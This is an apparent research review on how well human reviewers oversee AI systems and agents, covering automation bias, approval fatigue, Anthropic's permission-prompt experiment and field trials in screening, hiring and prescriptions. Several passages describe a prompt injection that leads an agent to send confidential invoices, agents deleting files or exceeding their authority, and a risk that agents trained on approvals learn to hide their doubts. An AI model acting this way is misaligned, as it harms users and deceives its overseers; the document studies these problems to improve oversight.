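The starting point affects which mistakes are likely. When the AI advises, its suggestion changes nothing unless the person adopts it, so the typical loss comes from ignoring good advice. When a person reviews the AI's answer, it stands unless they change it, so a careless reviewer leaves the AI's errors in place. But as the refund examples showed, careless approval can't make the combination less accurate than the AI alone. That happens only when people spoil more of the AI's answers than they correct. So where the AI was the stronger party and accuracy was the measure, the experiments that found a loss are evidence that people rejected correct answers from the AI too often. They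 provide little evidence about rubber-stamping, a common worry about human-in-the-loop AI that needs its own experiments.

Nor does the average tell us much about selective review, because people in an advice experiment normally work on every case.

Recchia and colleagues studied a situation closer to review. They gave people answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and told them it was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, people researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

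Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone. They propose that people simply answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The result had suggested that non-experts could catch a model's mistakes by cross-examining it, but on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right.

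That strategy can produce real synergy, and it requires no skill in judging the model's arguments. A clerk might know that a courier lost a van full of parcels on Tuesday, overrule the agent on those orders and accept its decision on all the others. The gain lasts only while the clerk knows things the agent doesn't, so it disappears once somebody connects the courier's incident reports to the agent's database. For the same reason, Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as models learn more.

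### Overruling an AI that is usually right

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) measured what happens when workers worry about how their use of AI looks. Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as cats, boats and clocks. For each image, the worker chose a category, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch if the two differed. Almog told all the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

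A personnel specialist then rated the workers, and a higher rating improved their chance of being rehired at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same AI-assisted task.

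Among workers whose reliance on AI stayed private, 55.3% of first answers were correct. Their accuracy rose to 79.1% with the AI's recommendations, but it would have been 85% if they had accepted every one. On about 17% of images, they kept an answer that differed from the AI's. These figures imply that the AI was right about 34 percentage points more often than the workers on those images.

Workers switched to the AI's answer on 26.2% of images when the specialist could see their reliance on it, compared with 30.5% when their reliance was private, and their accuracy fell to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but it was no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. When Almog simulated randomly cancelling 14% of the private group's switches, accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

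The task left room for synergy, because the AI misclassified some images that were easy for people. About a quarter of workers in the private group reached the AI's 85% accuracy, compared with 18.5% of the others. Some who did may have been lucky, since each worker sorted only 50 images. Still, it was possible to overrule the AI well, but most people overruled it too often.

The workers' worry about appearances was reasonable. Almog later had some of them rate one another and tied each rater's bonus to the accuracy of the worker they were matched with. The raters still marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record didn't help either. Several said this raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

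A shop that treats frequent overrides as a sign of diligence would give its clerks the same incentive. In the formula for errors after review, that incentive would raise *f*, the share of correct refunds that the clerk spoils, and might do little to raise *d*, the share of errors the clerk corrects. The effect may be larger or smaller at a refund desk, however. Almog used an image classifier from a 2022 study, and the workers committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a clerk who sees the agent's decision first has no earlier answer to defend.

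### Two results with an arm missing

On office tasks, people with AI have done much better than AI alone. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, compared AI agents working autonomously with experts who could use agents as tools. In medicine, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in the journal *Science*, in which an AI system diagnosed simulated patients far more accurately than physicians did. Neither study reported results for all three arms:

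| Study | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almog, reliance private | 55.3% | 85% | 79.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Not tested | About 60% for the best agent | 80.7% |
| Microsoft AI, hardest cases | 22% without references, 36% with | 83% | Not reported |

Tang and colleagues built five simulated workspaces for roles such as logistics manager and researcher. They contain 20,476 files in total, including old drafts, emails and several versions of the same report. A typical task might be to write a weekly report from earlier documents and recent project updates, without being told which files matter. Twenty experts attempted 100 such tasks. An AI judge scored the work against checklists that averaged 19 items per task. The 80.7% figure is therefore the share of checklist items met, not the share of tasks done correctly.

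The agents' average score fell from 51.4% on easy tasks to 35.7% on hard ones, while the experts' score held up. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the experts' ability to see how files relate to one another. The agents' results also depended heavily on the scaffold. On a task to turn the records of a two-day strategy meeting into a presentation, the model GLM-5.1 met 21 of the 25 checklist items with one scaffold and none with another.

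This is good evidence that companies needed people for these tasks with the agents available in May 2026. It isn't evidence of synergy, because nobody measured the experts without AI. They might have scored 75% or 85% alone, so we can't tell whether the agents helped or hindered them. The experts also ran the work. They received the instructions and files and decided what to give an agent, so the result doesn't show that someone reviewing an agent's finished presentation could raise its score from 60% to 80%. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the test, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

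The Microsoft study has the opposite gap. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation worked in an early version. It used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system began with a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate AI held the case file and revealed only what was asked for. For tests that the real doctors had never run, it invented plausible results, because a missing result would have revealed that the test wasn't part of the original workup.

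The physicians in that version had no access to search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The *Science* version made a fairer comparison by including physicians with textbooks and internet search. They got 36% of the cases right, compared with 22% for physicians without those aids, 박 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The score for people alone therefore depends a good deal on what researchers let them use. On more typical emergency cases, the AI system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The same report cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams.

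These results are strong evidence that the AI system is better than a generalist at this simulated task, but because the physicians and the AI always worked separately, the results don't show whether a physician should check its diagnoses. By the break-even formula, a physician with the final say over the hardest cases would improve on the AI's 83% only if the share of its wrong diagnoses they corrected was more than 4.9 times the share of its right diagnoses they changed to wrong ones. On the emergency cases, the ratio would have to exceed 4. A physician who could solve few of the cases alone might still reach these ratios by overruling the AI rarely and for good reasons, such as a symptom it had never asked about.

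Microsoft is preparing a hospital study in Boston of how its diagnostic AI performs alongside clinicians, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). To test whether the two together do better than either alone, the researchers would also have to record what the AI and the clinicians would each have diagnosed separately.

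## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Where the AI was stronger, people who received its advice lost accuracy by rejecting its correct answers. Someone reviewing an agent's work can also fail by approving wrong answers. If the reviewer approves nearly all of them, *d*, the share of errors the reviewer corrects, is close to zero, and the review is only nominal.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

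- *Causal power*: the person can change the outcome. A clerk who can comment on a refund but not stop it lacks this power.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the case, the system and the available options. A clerk who sees only "Refund $80: approve?" does not.
- *Self-control*: the person can make a decision, carry it out and keep their attention on the task. An exhausted clerk may be unable to.
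- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly. A clerk whose bonus depends on closing refunds quickly has a reason not to.

A reviewer needs all four, but how much of each depends on the case. Someone who knows enough to review a $20 refund may not know enough to review a $2,000 one.

Time and skill matter because the four conditions depend on them. A clerk in a hurry learns less about each case, and one who has only a split second to act may be unable to stop the payment. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence separately because the four conditions already cover knowing what to do and being able to do it.

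Some measures help with one condition and harm another. If clerks have to write a report whenever they overrule the agent, they may check more carefully, but they may also let a doubtful refund through because refusing it is hard to justify. In the refund desk example, the reports could lower both *f*, the share of correct refunds that the clerk spoils, and *d*.

Reviewers can't always tell whether their own review is effective. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect or code that visibly failed. They recorded what participants did, where they looked and how they rated themselves. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence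 of the defect but misread it. To establish that its review works, a company therefore has to know which cases were wrong and count how many the reviewers corrected, because asking reviewers or counting their clicks isn't enough.

### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent by default no longer asks most individual and team subscribers to approve each action. Instead, an automated check reads each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

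Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it.

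The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using the testers and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, up from 89.0% with the automated check alone. The gain is small because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

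The testers weren't working on their own projects, however, so they would have lost nothing from a deleted database. Developers protecting their own work would probably be more careful, but they would have to catch six and a half times as many commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, and all the commands were clearly dangerous, the kind the check is designed to block. The study doesn't show how well the testers or the check would detect a subtler mistake, such as a refund for the wrong amount. It also doesn't test whether programmers catch errors when they read an agent's finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats reviewing code and approving actions as separate tasks, because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. It notes that researchers know little about whether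 careful code reviewers are equally careful when approving actions.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it did not publish how often the check blocked harmless commands. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would detect 100% of the dangerous ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms are not constant. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, so at most about 10% included a false alarm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

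The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the errors they missed, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

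In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action. This doesn't prove that they review carelessly, because most requests are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though some may simply prefer a different approach rather than see an error in the plan. The higher rejection rate still suggests that people are willing to disagree with the agent when it asks about something they understand and care about.

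Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model assessed how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

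These are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic did not publish how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones, there would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automated ones, so the automated mode would be slightly worse overall. People also chose which mode to use, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data. The production figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment, in which the testers and the automated check judged the same commands.

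### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. For example, police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

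This bias often comes from a sensible habit. People can't check everything, so they tend to check a system less once it has been right many times. As one person told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The habit saves time as long as the agent is right, but it doesn't help people tell when the agent is about to be wrong.

Approval fatigue depends on the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt lacked the information users needed to make an informed decision. A request to run a script, for instance, may look routine but not show which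 files the script will delete. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes problems.

Automation bias and approval fatigue can both produce a record of constant approval. Fatigue gets worse as a clerk reviews more refunds, but automation bias can affect even the first one of the morning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A shop that takes a high approval rate as a sign of trust may give the agent more freedom just when its clerks have stopped checking the refunds.

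Reviewers can also lose track of what a system is doing, which researchers call loss of situational awareness. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and other industrial processes. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who only supervise an automatic system lack this knowledge when the system suddenly needs help. A clerk is in much the same position when an AI agent works on a case for three hours and then asks the clerk to approve its next step.

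Watching the system the whole time doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A reviewer's skill can fade too. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely use it, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by doing the work and seeing the results. A clerk who has spent a year approving refunds may have forgotten how to investigate a difficult one. The first clerks to supervise an agent learned the job before it arrived, but their successors may never have decided a refund themselves, and the cases the agent can't handle are likely to be the hardest.

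In many office tasks, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A clerk may need ten minutes to find the right order among several similar ones but only seconds to confirm that the agent's choice has the right name, date and price. Bainbridge argued that when a company automates decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a human asked to judge whether those decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task". That is too strong for tasks like the clerk's. The argument applies better to judgements that a reviewer can't check without redoing the work.

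### Whether oversight wears reviewers down

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires attention, knowledge of the work and an understanding of what the agent has done so far. But people who hand work to agents have fewer occasions to investigate, weigh evidence and solve problems themselves, so they become less able to supervise the agent the longer they use it.

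Poor review may also affect how companies train their agents, because if a developer treats users' approvals as evidence of good work, training can reward whatever gets approved. A tired clerk might approve refunds more readily when the agent sends short, confident summaries. An agent trained on those approvals could learn to leave out the doubts that would have made the clerk look more closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report observing the complete cycle.

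The position paper draws on evidence about automation, students and people's accounts of working with AI. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. That finding is preliminary, and the study didn't measure whether those people became worse at detecting errors. To test the paper's central claim, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is evidence of fatigue or habit rather than lasting loss of skill.

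Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will need less oversight, but they answer that nobody has yet demonstrated AI that needs none. An agent with a narrow job could still pass the break-even point for full review.

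### Green's case against relying on reviewers

If reviewers often miss errors, a rule that requires human review may protect people less than it appears to. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

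Green argues that none of the three approaches works reliably. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy by having a person approve each decision with little or no review. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently overruled an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and some studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that require meaningful review usually ask that reviewers understand the algorithm. But in the experiments Green cites, explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones.

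Green also objects that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system bore more responsibility than those who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

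Most of this evidence predates AI agents and concerns algorithms that give a score or a match. Green also acknowledges a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors. The evidence therefore shows that human review is unreliable, though it sometimes catches errors.

Green concludes that if an agency trusts an algorithm only because people will frequently overrule it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is sensible for prison sentences but too strict as a general rule. A clerk who cuts an agent's wrong refunds from 100 to 58 may still make the agent worth using. Green's main proposal suits both cases. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision in writing, provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. A shop doesn't need public approval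 for its refund agent, but it could require the same evidence.

### Better information for reviewers

Some researchers have tested whether reviewers do better when they can see more of what the agent did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are allowed, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

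In one study, 80 volunteers each saw 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four kinds of prompt. The final design contained the same facts as the most detailed log, but it connected the earlier steps to the request and stated their combined effect.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | Break-even share of unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
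| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 15.6% |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 15.0% |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 15.6% |
| Same facts, linked, with the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 15.7% |

The better prompts led people to catch more unsafe requests but also to refuse more legitimate ones, and both rates rose in almost the same proportion. The break-even point in the last column, calculated with the earlier formula f/(d + f), therefore barely changes. If every mistake counts equally, review with any of these prompts does more good than harm only when more than about 15% of requests are unsafe.

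However, mistakes with permission prompts are rarely equally harmful. Refusing a legitimate request may only cause a delay, while sending out confidential invoices can't be undone. If approving an unsafe request is 100 times as harmful as refusing a legitimate one, the break-even share falls to about 0.2%. Above that share, the better prompts bring a larger benefit because they stop more unsafe requests.

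The evidence for the final design is weaker than the evidence for showing more information. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the final design than with the full log, but the 95% interval was from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The final design also did no better on violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with each design.

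Even with the shortest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and they saw only 12, half of which were unsafe. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so a company shouldn't expect its staff to match the volunteers' rates.

Better presentation can also make reviewers more confident without helping them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket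 and guessed it. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them found the right answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between designs, so the gap may not be due to the designs alone. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong price there.

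In the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the relevant parts of the agent's record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%), compared with 35 (72.9%) using the ordinary record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

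Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old one. Both estimates are imprecise because the study was small. Still, if a company asked its reviewers whether the new interface helped, they could answer enthusiastically even if they missed as many errors as before.

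### Fewer and larger decisions

If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking them about more actions can make a workflow less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that safety peaks when an agent refers only some of its risky actions to a person. The rates from Anthropic's experiment show how this can happen. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If a filter sends a reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 17% of those, they would stop about 1.4 on average. If the reviewer instead sees all 1,000 in random order, and catches only 5% of the dangerous ones after the first 50, they would stop about 0.6.

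Even the better arrangement misses most of the dangerous actions, so review still needs to be more effective with a filter in place. The filter can also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that automated permission systems missed some attempts by agents to exceed their authority when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

Reviewers can also make fewer decisions by approving a whole plan or a finished batch of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that requests to run a single command are the most common kind in actual products and give reviewers the least information. A plan at least shows what the agent is trying to achieve. The manager who approved 200 refunds for the same cancelled concert made one decision about the whole batch.

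Anthropic's figures show that people reject plans far more often than single actions, but nobody planted errors in those plans, so the detection rate for plans is unknown. An agent may also depart from an approved plan. A reviewer who agrees to refund everyone who had a ticket wouldn't catch an order that the agent wrongly put on the list. Reviewing plans therefore works only if something also checks that the agent's actions stay within the plan, as the match against ticket sales did. A clerk could then look at a sample of the results.

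### Friction, rotation and practice

Deliberate friction makes reviewers think before they approve. A clerk might have to decide on a refund before seeing the agent's answer, or state what evidence would change their mind. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision first improved the way people worked with algorithms. Sterz and colleagues note, however, that people accept a system less readily when it forces them to think about a case first.

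This kind of friction counters automation bias, so it may not help people who already reject too many correct answers. Almog's freelancers committed to an answer first and still overruled the AI too often. Almog did not test a group that saw the recommendation first, so the experiment can't show whether committing first helped or hurt. A shop that introduces this step should measure *f* as well as *d*.

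Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks to address fatigue. Neither they nor Anthropic tested whether a break restores a reviewer's attention. If breaks restored it completely, the testers' detection rate might have stayed at about 17% instead of falling to 5%. They would still have missed about five in six dangerous commands, so rotation can't be enough when reviewers do badly from the start.

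To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want reviewers to do some of their work without AI. If a refund takes six minutes by hand, 50 a week would take five hours. The shop could also measure how well clerks do without AI by recording how many of these refunds they get right. Neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues tested how much practice a reviewer of AI agents needs, or whether practice helps them detect errors.

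Training also solves only part of the problem. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who are shown a system's mistakes during training are better at recognising such errors later. But according to Green, automation bias persists even after people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

### Planted test errors

A shop can measure *d* directly by adding refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many the clerk corrects. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to give reviewers a reason to stay careful. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break, a change of task or more training when a planted error is missed. They also warn that a company could use the results to monitor employees and judge their performance, which might lead clerks to concentrate on spotting the planted errors.

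Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, people made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. A shop can limit this loss of trust by planting few errors and telling clerks it does this. It must also make sure it never pays out a planted refund, even if the clerk approves it.

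A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If the shop plants five wrong refunds a week for ten weeks and the clerk corrects 30 of the 50, the estimate of *d* is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The shop can't estimate *f* from planted errors. For that, it has to find out how often the agent was right in the cases the clerk changed.

The size of the planted errors also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If the shop plants only absurd refunds, such as $8,000 for an $80 jacket, it will overestimate how well clerks catch ordinary mistakes.

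Reviewers may also recognise an error without correcting it. The experts gave clearly lower agreement scores to the planted errors than to correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% where the AI was right. The refund desk should therefore count an error as caught only if the clerk stops or corrects the payment, not if they mark the case as doubtful and let it through.

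## Results from real workplaces

Most experiments on reviewers used volunteers, freelancers or hired testers, and nobody outside the study suffered when they missed an error. In live work the errors reach patients, job applicants and customers, but employers rarely compare a new arrangement with the one it replaced. Two large randomised trials made that comparison. In both, the AI did one part of the work and people did another.

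### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial of a different arrangement involving 105,934 women. An AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious findings on the images.

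An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, only about one scan in eight got a second reader.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
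| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the woman's next screening round, or within two years of her final one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed the test, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

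The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 were found later. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous after that, and others might never have. The expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

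AI support did not noticeably increase false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when using AI support and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

A radiologist read every scan, but the sorting was fully autonomous because nobody checked the AI's decision that a scan needed only one reader. When researchers later ran the version of the AI used in MASAI on another set of scans, it gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but its result for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

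The trial had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, or in which the AI decided alone. It therefore can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks on the images, or measure how much the remaining radiologist contributed. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial.

### Job interviews in the Philippines

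In the second trial, the AI took over a whole stage of the work, the job interview. PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly divided 67,056 applications that the company received over three months into three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed applicants in the first group, human recruiters interviewed those in the second, and those in the third could choose between the two. Every applicant who completed the interview then took a standard test of language and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

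Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Only 15% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 36% predicted fewer.

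Leniency by recruiters does not seem to explain the higher offer rate. Recruiters did score the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, mostly by giving a middle score instead of a low one. But if they had lowered their standards, more of the people they hired should have dropped out. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

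They attribute the gain to more consistent interviews, which brought out more of the information that recruiters need. A difference in who judged the applicants may also have contributed. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, whereas those who judged an AI interview had never spoken to the applicant. When judging AI interviews, recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test. A company might get part of the benefit without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

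The hiring process did not get faster. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the AI made first contact after a median of 0.32 days, compared with 0.51 for recruiters. But the wait from that contact to an offer was 6.69 days with the AI and 2.58 without it, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

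Nobody approved the AI's questions before it asked them. A recruiter who listened to a poor interview could discount it, but couldn't go back and ask a better question. About 7% of the AI's interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls the trial "unusually direct outcome evidence". The trial is good evidence for letting AI collect information that people then use to decide, at least for entry-level jobs at this company. It provides no evidence on whether people should make the decision, since the AI never made one. The University of Chicago, Google's cloud research programme and a Swiss research foundation funded Jabarian's work. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid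 advisory post at the company as Chief AI Economist.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's experiment with the company Doctronic is meant to go much further. When a patient asks for a renewal, the chatbot confirms their identity, asks about their medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the chatbot can then send the renewal to a local pharmacy or pass the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled it did not plan to intervene.

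The plan reduces physician review in stages. In the first phase, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts of the second phase differ. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, describes a later review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on 10% of cases. The third phase relies on random samples. Even then, a pharmacist could refer any renewal to a physician, so a person would have some chance to object before the patient received the medicine.

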